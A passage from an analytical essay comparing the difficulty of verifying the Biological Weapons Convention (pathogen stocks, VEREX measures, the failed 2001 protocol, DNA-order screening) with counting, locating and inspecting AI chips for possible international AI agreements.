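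A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use of biological weapons. Members also agreed in 1986 to exchange voluntary annual reports, called confidence-building measures. By 1993, only 58 of the treaty's more than 130 members had reported at least once, and only 12 had done so in all seven rounds, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The number of reporting members has since risen to 113, according to the treaty's support unit, as cited in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* However, 74 of them restricted access to their reports.

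### What an inspector would see

A state could declare its pathogen stocks, as it could a store of plutonium, by listing which microbes it keeps, in which freezers and in how many vials. An inspector could then count the vials and test a few against their labels. Even a perfect match would reveal little about purpose, because hospitals, veterinary laboratories and vaccine makers all need samples of the diseases they work on. The verification specialist Trevor Findlay warned in *Hard proof or soft evidence*, an openDemocracy essay written during the Iraq inspections of 2002–03, that positively identifying a dangerous agent at a research site is unlikely to prove offensive intent. Many pathogens also live in soil, animals or patients, so nobody can state the total supply, and inspectors cannot find a hidden stock by subtracting the declared one from it.

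Fermenters are vessels in which microbes grow under controlled conditions. An inspector could locate and measure them, read the operating logs and take samples, but the owner could truthfully say that identical vessels make antibiotics, vaccines or beer. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that earlier efforts to restrict biological weapons even considered restricting breweries. Sampling is less useful than at an enrichment plant because staff can clean a biological site quickly.

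Such equipment is also hard to track through trade. The Australia Group, an informal association of exporting countries, agreed in the early 1990s to control sales of biological equipment. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, judged at the time that many of the items would remain available on the world market unless more countries joined, and that the nature of biological agents made the controls hard to enforce. Purchases can still reveal a weapons programme, as Iraq's unexplained imports of growth media (the nutrients that microbes feed on) did in the 1990s.

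High-containment laboratories are more distinctive. They have sealed rooms and filtered air to keep microbes from escaping, and a state could declare the address, size and safety level of each one. But they need these features to protect staff and neighbours whatever the research is for. The treaty also permits work on defences against biological weapons, so a military laboratory can study dangerous agents in secret without breaking it. SIPRI (2026) reports that high- and medium-containment laboratories are becoming more common, which makes a new one less remarkable. It also describes their switch from paper to digital records, which are more plentiful and detailed, as an opportunity, though an inspector would still need permission to read them.

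People and their know-how are harder to declare usefully. A government could list its microbiologists and their posts, but a scientist trained for public health has much of the knowledge a weapons programme would want, and can take it to another job without any inventory showing a loss. Even so, people have supplied some of the best evidence. In an openDemocracy essay, Findlay compares the biological inspector to a detective who studies the careers of leading scientists, military training manuals, import records and the security around particular buildings. A research group that suddenly stops publishing may also merit questions, though it may equally have lost its funding.

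DNA synthesis orders are the easiest of these objects to count. DNA carries biological instructions in the sequence of its nucleotides, and specialist companies make DNA to match a sequence that a customer sends them. Every order therefore has a buyer, a date, a length and an exact content, and a company could report all four. But the order cannot show the buyer's purpose. A laboratory that orders a fragment of a dangerous virus may want it to develop a diagnostic test.

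Genetic sequence data are an organism's genetic instructions stored as text in a computer file. A state could declare its databases and an inspector could search them, but anyone with access could have copied a file without changing the original, as with AI model weights. Finding a pathogen's genome on a hard disk would prove very little, because researchers share such files to track outbreaks and design vaccines.

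### Why there is no significant quantity

Someone who has stolen 1 kg of plutonium and needs 8 kg must find another 7 kg. Bacteria make up the difference themselves. Take a harmless laboratory bacterium that doubles every 30 minutes. If nothing limits its growth, a stock of *N₀* cells becomes, after *t* hours,

*N = N₀ × 2^(2t)*

A bacterium that divides every 30 minutes can double 48 times in a day, producing 2^48 cells, or about 2.8 × 10^14. Real cultures fall short of this ceiling because they run short of food and space, but it shows how little the starting stock matters. Destroying all but a millionth of a plutonium stock would end a weapons programme. If an agreement forced a laboratory to destroy the same share of its bacteria, the laboratory could in principle restore the original number in 20 doublings, or ten hours, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million.

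No one has been able to set a biological equivalent of the IAEA's 8 kg threshold, because for an organism that can reproduce, the amount that matters is close to a single living cell. No inspector can promise to notice the loss of one. Reproduction also makes a material balance unreliable. It would miss a theft if the remaining culture had regrown to replace what was taken, and it would show an enormous discrepancy at an honest laboratory that had grown a large culture for an experiment.

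Toxins are an exception because they do not reproduce, so the weight held matters, although each toxin would need its own threshold because they differ greatly in strength. Where health authorities have eliminated a disease from nature and confined the remaining samples to a few named laboratories, finding any sample elsewhere would also be a serious matter. For most microbes, the capacity to grow them is more informative than the size of the stock, but that capacity depends on vessels, nutrients and skilled staff, which have the most innocent explanations.

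Lewis argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to deploy, and that they may infect the attacker's own side. The later steps, which turn a culture into a usable weapon, might therefore give inspectors more to find. Findlay doubts this because tests of delivery systems mostly look like any other military experiment, and because Britain and the United States ran outdoor trials with harmless substitutes for years without the public noticing.

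### Twenty-one measures

In 1991 the treaty's members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine whether verification was technically possible. The group met four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth. VEREX's *Report* (1993) lists the 21 measures that delegations proposed. Twelve work from outside a site, including reading a country's scientific publications and laws, collecting data on transfers, exchanging declarations, and watching from satellites, aircraft or the ground. The nine on-site measures include exchange visits, interviews, visual inspection, audits, sampling, medical examinations of staff, and permanent monitoring by instruments or resident inspectors.

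The experts assessed how much information each measure would provide, what it would cost, whether it could distinguish prohibited from permitted work, and how it would affect research and trade secrets. They agreed that no measure could settle the question of compliance by itself, and that some could never distinguish lawful from unlawful activity when applied alone. Many measures would first need agreed lists of agents, which the experts thought would be difficult to draw up. But they concluded by consensus that some measures would strengthen the treaty.

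Much of the case for verification depends on combining measures. VEREX examined five combinations, including one of declarations, information from other governments, satellite images and visual inspection. It found that a combination could direct inspectors to the right places and improve their chances of telling prohibited from permitted work. But some weaknesses remained, and some combinations made them worse.

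A calculation with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose that inspectors apply five measures to every relevant site in a country. Each measure has a 20% chance of raising suspicion at an illicit site and a 5% chance of raising it at an innocent one, and the errors are independent. If one suspicion is enough to start an investigation, the chance of investigating the illicit site is

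*1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%*

The same rule would send investigators to about 23% of the innocent sites, or some 226 needless investigations if the country has 1,000 such sites. If the inspectors instead wait for two suspicions, they investigate only about 23 innocent sites but have a 26% chance of investigating the illicit one. A government planning a secret programme might still hesitate, because a 26% risk every year adds up to 78% over five years. This calculation is flawed because it assumes that the measures work independently of each other and from year to year. One well-prepared cover story, such as a real vaccine plant in the same building, could defeat all five measures every year.

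The group also heard the results of trial inspections. Canada and the Netherlands had held one at a large vaccine plant, and Britain had held one at a pilot plant for pharmaceuticals. All three countries reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial secrets. This is useful evidence against the common objection that inspections would expose such secrets, though it comes from only two sites, both with willing hosts. The trials don't show whether inspectors would have caught an operator trying to deceive them.

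### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, yet it committed the worst known violation, starting almost as soon as the treaty took effect. It built a very large offensive programme, much of it in institutes that were civilian on paper. In 1979, people in Sverdlovsk fell ill after an accidental release from a military site. The United States voiced suspicions the following year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not disprove this until after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from a scientist who defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

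"Undetected" is therefore slightly too strong, since one government had suspicions for years. The treaty provided no way to turn those suspicions into a finding, because there were no declarations to check and no right to enter a building.

In the early 1990s, British and American scientists got inside several of the institutes. At one, according to openDemocracy, technical staff acknowledged research on a particularly dangerous virus, but senior officials then contradicted them and could not properly explain why the virus was there. At another, their hosts passed off explosive test chambers as equipment for agricultural projects and said that sealed milling machines were for grinding salt. Findlay concludes that inspections can obtain real evidence of a biological weapons programme, but that governments and the public tend to treat it only as grounds for suspicion.

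The visits are better evidence for inspection than that verdict suggests. Cover stories that had worked well at a distance were less convincing in front of the machines, and staff who had not agreed on their answers gave each other away. But the defector had told the visitors where to go and what to ask. Ordinary inspectors working through a list of declared sites would not usually have that advantage.

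### The protocol that failed in 2001

After VEREX, the treaty's members set up the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding agreement. Its mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) reproduce, called for measures that would cover all relevant facilities while being reliable, cost-effective and as unintrusive as possible. The negotiators considered visits to randomly selected sites to check on openness, visits to clear up doubts about a declaration, and visits to give a state help it had asked for. Investigations, the equivalent of challenge inspections in other treaties, would have dealt with serious suspicions.

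Negotiators had a full draft of the protocol by April 2001. On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States rejected it. According to Smithson, the stated reasons were that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify the treaty and that its inspections would endanger national security secrets and proprietary trade information. Findlay thinks the United States was even more worried that inspectors might misread its biodefence work, honestly or maliciously, and accuse it of a violation. Less than two months after the rejection, the *New York Times* revealed secret Pentagon projects close to the line between defence and offence, which the United States had not included in its voluntary reports. The negotiations never recovered, and in 2002 members replaced them with yearly discussions.

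Ten years earlier, Ronald Lehman, head of the US arms control agency, had already told the treaty's members that it was "not effectively verifiable and we do not know any way to make it so", so the technical objection was not an excuse invented for the occasion. Neither the growth arithmetic nor the Soviet record proves him wrong. A state could have declared its vaccine plants, received visitors there and worked on weapons elsewhere, and a clean record of visits might then have given other states false confidence.

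Supporters of verification asked for less than proof. If inspectors had a right to visit, a cheating state would have to keep its purchases, staffing, buildings and paperwork consistent with a false story for years, and a defector or a careless answer could expose it. BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* (2011) accepts that a foolproof system would be very hard to build, but holds that some aspects of the treaty can be verified. By that standard, a system could be worthwhile even if it caught only some violations.

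The American objections also conflicted with each other. The natural way to catch more cheats was to give inspectors more access, but that would have increased the risk to trade and military secrets. No redrafting could have satisfied both objections, and the one about secrecy has little to do with how microbes behave. The United States had by then accepted international inspections of its commercial chemical plants, which also have secrets to protect. Biology made the protocol weak, but commercial secrecy and the politics of biodefence contributed at least as much to its failure.

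### The negotiations in December 2026

The working group that took up verification again after the treaty's 2022 review conference also covers transparency, scientific developments, national laws, international cooperation, help for states under attack, and institutional and financial questions. Its tenth session, the last before its mandate expires, runs from 7 to 11 December 2026 in Geneva. According to The Brussels Times, Guterres reminded the delegates that the treaty also lacks a permanent body to assess new science and a dedicated mechanism for cooperation.

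The group works by consensus, so one objection can stop it. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegations had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report by the end of August. But no state has to honour its agreement to a paragraph unless the whole report is adopted, so that figure overstates how safe the text is. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. On verification, the United States questioned the references to "legally-binding" arrangements, while India wanted any system to treat all members equally. A compromise that used language from the treaty's prohibitions then settled most of what the verification talks might cover.

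Trade may be the harder problem. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a deep split between states that want easier access to biological materials and technology and states that insist on their right to refuse exports. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

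An agreement in Geneva would not create an inspectorate. The December 2025 draft proposed another working group, open to all members, to develop verification measures, legally binding or not. Members would have to act on the report at their next five-yearly review conference, in 2027. The one after that is due in 2032.

### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had blocked the protocol. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it a meaningful change of rhetoric and noted that Russia quickly described the idea as "brilliant".

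More than a year after the speech, the government has said very little about what the system would be and has published no design. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an account by a long-time observer of the Geneva meetings, found no fact sheet, concept note or working paper behind the speech. At an event in Geneva on 15 December 2025, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, investigate outbreaks and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification only at the end, without connecting it to AI. CBW Events' daily reports on the August 2026 session describe American positions on several issues but mention no AI proposal.

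In a modest version, software could compare a state's annual report with its publications, patents, purchases and budgets, in many languages, and flag inconsistencies for a human analyst to examine. Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a one-year voluntary trial of this kind, in which the output would be used to question the state concerned, never to reach a verdict. This would in effect speed up the monitoring of published information that VEREX studied in 1992.

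The software would have the same weaknesses. If it could read only public reports, it would have access to 39 of the 113, and most of its questions would go to the governments that had been most open. It would also have more data on rich countries, which publish more. Even if it found an unusual purchase quickly, the state could give a peaceful reason for it, and the treaty gives nobody the right to go and check.

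### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA can check each order before they fill it. They compare the requested sequence with a list of sequences of concern, which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and they check who the customer is. For years they did this voluntarily. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers.

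NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the screening rules, which take full effect in October 2027. A certified supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of sequences and test the screening systems with simulated attacks. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. Except for limited offline use, new machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

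This policy is the closest thing in biology to nuclear accounting. It has a unit, a record of each transaction, an outside body that tests the measuring instrument, and a penalty. Its main limit is coverage. Privately funded laboratories and companies are exempt, and suppliers that serve only them have little reason to pay for screening. A Chinese news report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), quotes American specialists on other gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that older benchtop machines remain in use, that the policy stops at the American border, and that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work.

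Some of these gaps could narrow. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded research, and Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that even without a treaty, foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the 90% refers to the suppliers that screen, meeting both targets could still leave up to 28% of all suppliers without effective screening. Sentinel Bio also wants to keep attackers from finding out which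 suppliers those are. That secrecy is sensible for security, but it complicates verification because other governments would want to see the same test results that attackers would find useful.

A list of known dangerous sequences also may not contain a close match for a newly designed one, so screening systems will increasingly have to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does. Lewis notes that in August 2026 American researchers used AI to design new viruses that attack only bacteria. NTI wants Congress to have NIST test screening systems against AI-designed sequences.

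Even complete screening coverage would not solve the treaty's main problem. Screening checks customers and works best against individuals or small groups who depend on a commercial supplier, but the treaty binds governments, which can build their own synthesizers and decide which orders to flag.

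## Counting and locating AI chips

Very few governments could make an advanced AI chip, though many could build a DNA synthesizer. As of 2023, the Taiwanese company TSMC made more than 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Only a few companies design AI chips. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry.

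This makes chips the part of AI that most resembles fissile material. They are expensive physical objects that don't multiply. Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, has sold for roughly $25,000. In large numbers, chips are also hard to hide because they need so much electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the power demand of all AI chips in January 2026 at over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes.

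Size and cost haven't stopped smugglers. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, contrasts this with Huang's statement to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggling does happen and that the supply chain has "sources of leakages".

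### From the factory to the scrapheap

A chip factory prints many copies of an AI chip's logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, on each silicon wafer, then tests them and discards the faulty ones. It has a record of how many wafers each customer ordered and how many dies passed. Another company supplies stacks of fast memory, and a packaging plant joins the memory to the logic. Epoch AI tracks the supply of logic, memory and packaging, and an inspector could do the same. A factory that secretly made 100,000 extra chips would need extra memory and packaging for them, so the suppliers' records would no longer match its own.

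The finished chip, now with a serial number, goes to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, which typically installs it with seven others in a server or 71 others in a rack. It may then pass through a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Each sale produces an invoice, and each border crossing produces a customs declaration and sometimes an export licence. But different companies and governments hold these records, and every sale is another opportunity for smuggling.

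Inspectors can trace an installed chip through its rack position, network address, electricity bills and often a support contract with the manufacturer. The trail is weakest at the end of the chip's life. A seller of used servers may need only a private invoice, and a recycler may weigh the scrap without recording serial numbers. If owners could remove chips from the books just by reporting them destroyed, diverters would file false reports, so inspectors would have to watch the destruction or examine the remains.

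### A balance sheet for chips

With these records, inspectors could draw up a material balance for a country's chips, adding production and imports and subtracting exports and scrap. If the records show 10 million chips and inspectors can locate 99% of them, 100,000 are missing. That is several times the number needed to create one of the largest models in 2025, which Harack and colleagues put in the tens of thousands.

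Unlike plutonium in powders and liquids, chips can be counted individually, so a gap of 100,000 chips means that chips have left, somebody failed to record a sale, or an entry is false. Inspectors can investigate each case by serial number.

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from its founding in 2023 to November 2025, according to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports, unaccounted for.

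An inventory of AI chips has to record the model of each chip, and inspectors have to confirm it, because chips differ in computing power. Researchers commonly convert chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same amount of arithmetic per second. A chip from Blackwell, the generation after the H100, is worth about 2.5. Someone who replaced a Blackwell chip with an H100 would take about 60% of the computing power without changing the count.

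### How many chips exist, and how many were smuggled

Companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Between 12 and 16 million of these were probably running, depending on whether buyers take three months or six to install them. The total sold had tripled in a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If that growth continued through 2026, the total would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, and 1% of the total would be 500,000 H100-equivalents.

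Most of these figures are inferred from financial data. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's reported AI hardware revenue by estimated chip prices. For Google, it works from the revenue of Broadcom, Google's chip partner, and for Huawei it relies on outside analysts. The Nvidia estimates can be checked against Huang's disclosure that the company had shipped four million chips of the H100's generation and three million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These results are good for outside estimates, but the error on Blackwells alone is 460,000 chips.

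Smuggling is harder to measure. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and several groups have tried to estimate how many are smuggled in. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an early model. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, extended the model to 2025, and Epoch AI built its own.

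| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's median estimate of the AI chips smuggled into China is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. It combines two calculations. In the first, researchers added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. In the second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each handles in a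 year (roughly 200 to 12,000), which gave a median of 700,000.

The two results are reassuringly close, but the scaling step is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI estimates that investigators have detected between 10% and 80% of the smuggling, a range based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Each detected chip could therefore represent anywhere from 1.25 to ten smuggled chips.

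New allegations may also affect the starting total. Nearly nine-tenths of that total comes from two cases, Megaspeed and a scheme involving Supermicro employees, which Epoch AI treated as separate. On 8 December 2026, the US Justice Department added a Chinese executive to the Supermicro case. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege the executive was acting for Megaspeed. If they are right, Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice.

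Customs data can point to smuggling even when no one is caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the gap would be about 80,000 chips. Countries often classify the same shipment differently, so this is weak evidence by itself. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combines similar trade data with Chinese government and company records to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

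### Registers, serial numbers and seals

No government has a register that follows every AI chip from factory to scrap. In 2025, CNAS suggested a step towards one: the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control office, would require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership. American rules still depend mainly on licences. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will require licences for advanced-chip shipments to five more countries, with an exception for US-headquartered businesses.

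A register of AI chips depends on accurate customer names. CSIS reports that Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million advanced chips from TSMC, which American rules barred it from buying. TSMC presumably had a record of every order, but with the wrong customer listed. The people running a register would therefore need the power to find out who owns a buyer, as well as access to the factory.

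They would also have to match each entry to a physical object. Chip companies once did this by sending employees to watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls this expensive and open to abuse. A printed serial number is cheaper, but a smuggler can copy it or put it on another machine, and the American prosecutions include cases of relabelled goods. A secret cryptographic key inside the chip is harder to copy. The chip can use its key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed it.

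Someone who physically possesses a chip may be able to extract its key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying chips by small differences in their hardware instead, so that there is no key to steal. In small-scale tests, the method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. It would have to do nearly as well on millions of chips, since an error rate of 0.1% across 10 million chips would produce 10,000 false alarms.

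Inspectors could also seal servers as the IAEA seals plutonium cans. But a can may stay shut for years, while technicians have to open servers to replace failed parts, and each repair would break the seal and require a new check. Seals would be more practical on crates in transit or on stored chips. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that American officials hid tracking devices in some shipments they thought likely to be diverted. This can expose a smuggling route, but a tracker in the packaging reveals nothing about the chip once someone has unpacked it.

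### Locating a chip by signal delay

A satellite-navigation receiver is a poor way to locate a chip, because the signals don't penetrate well into data centres and are easy to fake. Most proposals use the speed of light instead. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the landmark measures how long this took. Since no signal travels faster than light,

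*distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2*

If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's answer 4 milliseconds after querying it, the chip is at most 600 km away. Mainland China is more than 1,500 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. Signals travel through optical fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light and wait at switches along the way, so the true distance is usually much less than the limit.

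Someone cheating can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so the test can prove that a chip is near a landmark but never that it is far from one. A slow reply may come from a smuggled chip or a congested network, and a chip that has been switched off sends no reply. The method is also too coarse for some borders, such as the one between Shenzhen and Hong Kong, because a single millisecond leaves 150 km of uncertainty.

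The most serious weakness is again the key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location. For example, a cheap computer in Singapore could answer location checks in place of a chip in Shanghai. The risk is smaller with smugglers than with governments that have specialist laboratories, and those governments are the adversaries an arms-control agreement must guard against.

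There is a strong case for trying location verification in export control. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* suggests that a firmware update might be enough, so companies could add it to some chips they have already sold. CSET's researchers compared five kinds of location check, including video inspections and inventory software, and concluded that only signal delay and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay in any of them. However, Feldgoise told Tavenner that signal delay has "serious limitations", and simulations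 can't show how smugglers would adapt.

Such checks are not yet compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and periodic audits could satisfy the requirement without any signal from the chip. In November negotiators were considering whether to include the bill, along with two others on chip security, in the annual defence bill.

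The industry has given conflicting answers on whether this would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing and that the company did not respond to requests to confirm the remark. Foster's account fits the physics better, since measuring a delay is routine and the hard part is protecting the key.

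China has its own objections. In July 2025 its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the company's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, answers that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This may satisfy an American buyer but is unlikely to satisfy Beijing, which would want both governments to examine the landmarks and software before it accepted such checks in a mutual agreement.

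### Satellites and electricity

Satellites can monitor data centres without anyone's permission. They can photograph a data centre under construction, including its cooling equipment and electrical substation, and infrared sensors can detect its waste heat. But the images can't show whether the servers inside hold AI chips or do other work, such as running a bank's accounts. Satellite images of the trucks at Isfahan had a similar limit, since they didn't show what the trucks were carrying.

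Electricity use helps to estimate how many chips a building could hold. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 100,000 missing H100s in one building would need about 110 megawatts, and a foreign intelligence agency would have a good chance of noticing. If they were spread over 100 buildings, each building would need 1.1 megawatts, which many factories already use. A group of 16 would draw about 18 kilowatts, roughly as much as two or three home chargers for electric cars. Chips stored in a warehouse draw no power. Newer chips also do more arithmetic per watt, so each year more compute can be hidden at the same power draw.

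For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for secret data centres. They add that developers are learning to spread one computation over many sites, which reduces the need for a single huge building. Power monitoring is still a useful second check. If a site declares 10,000 chips but uses enough electricity for 30,000, the operator needs to explain the discrepancy.

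### Counting on site

Physical inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. BIS and Nvidia already check some foreign buyers. Epoch AI quotes a report that a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to confirm the installation. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled.

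The Supermicro case shows how simple the deception can be. Prosecutors allege that the smugglers shipped the real servers to China and passed American inspections by showing replicas, according to the Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). No court has ruled on the charge. The IAEA uses assays to expose dummy fuel. Inspectors can do the equivalent for chips by connecting a server to a trusted laptop and giving the server a calculation that only the declared hardware could finish in time.

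Inspectors could detect a large diversion of chips by testing a small random sample of servers, but to detect a very small one they would have to test most of the servers. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers, and the operator has replaced 1% of the servers, or 125, with dummies. By the sampling formula the IAEA uses, testing 228 servers at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy. If the operator has replaced only two servers, the same chance requires about 8,500 tests.

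Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that the "periodic" audits in the Chip Security Act need not be random or at short notice, so a cheat could prepare for them. The criticism is fair, because chips are much easier to move than a centrifuge plant. With a week's warning, an owner with two sites could show inspectors the same servers twice. Simultaneous visits and recorded serial numbers would prevent that.

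### Moving chips into monitored sites

Inspectors would have fewer places to visit if AI chips were concentrated, and much of the stock already is. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. Declarations from these five companies could therefore cover most of this compute, but the remaining 29% is nearly six million H100-equivalents.

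*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor their use. The draft treaty was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI. Anyone keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the facilities, and tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some of their visits. The coalition would also control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment.

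The limit of 16 makes sense when compared with the treaty's training limits. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second. Sixteen of them, running at half their maximum speed, would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, above which the treaty bans training, and about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, above which a developer needs approval. The cluster rule therefore protects well against a banned run on one hidden cluster, but hardly at all against a smaller, unapproved run.

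The limit also leaves a gap for anyone with many small clusters. The 100,000 chips missing from the earlier inventory would make 6,250 groups of 16, each lawful by itself. The treaty would rely on intelligence agencies and informants to detect anyone assembling that many. Newer hardware makes this harder to do, because a rack of 72 Blackwells is equivalent to about 180 H100s, 11 times the limit. A cheat would have to break up the rack or buy smaller servers.

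Better chips will also make the rule stricter for honest owners. If the next two generations each bring another 2.5-fold gain, one chip will equal nearly 16 H100s, and a university with two of them would need international monitoring. Negotiators would then have to raise the limit, which would leave more compute unmonitored, or inspect many small owners. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and that verification could leak sensitive information.

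### Where chips differ from plutonium

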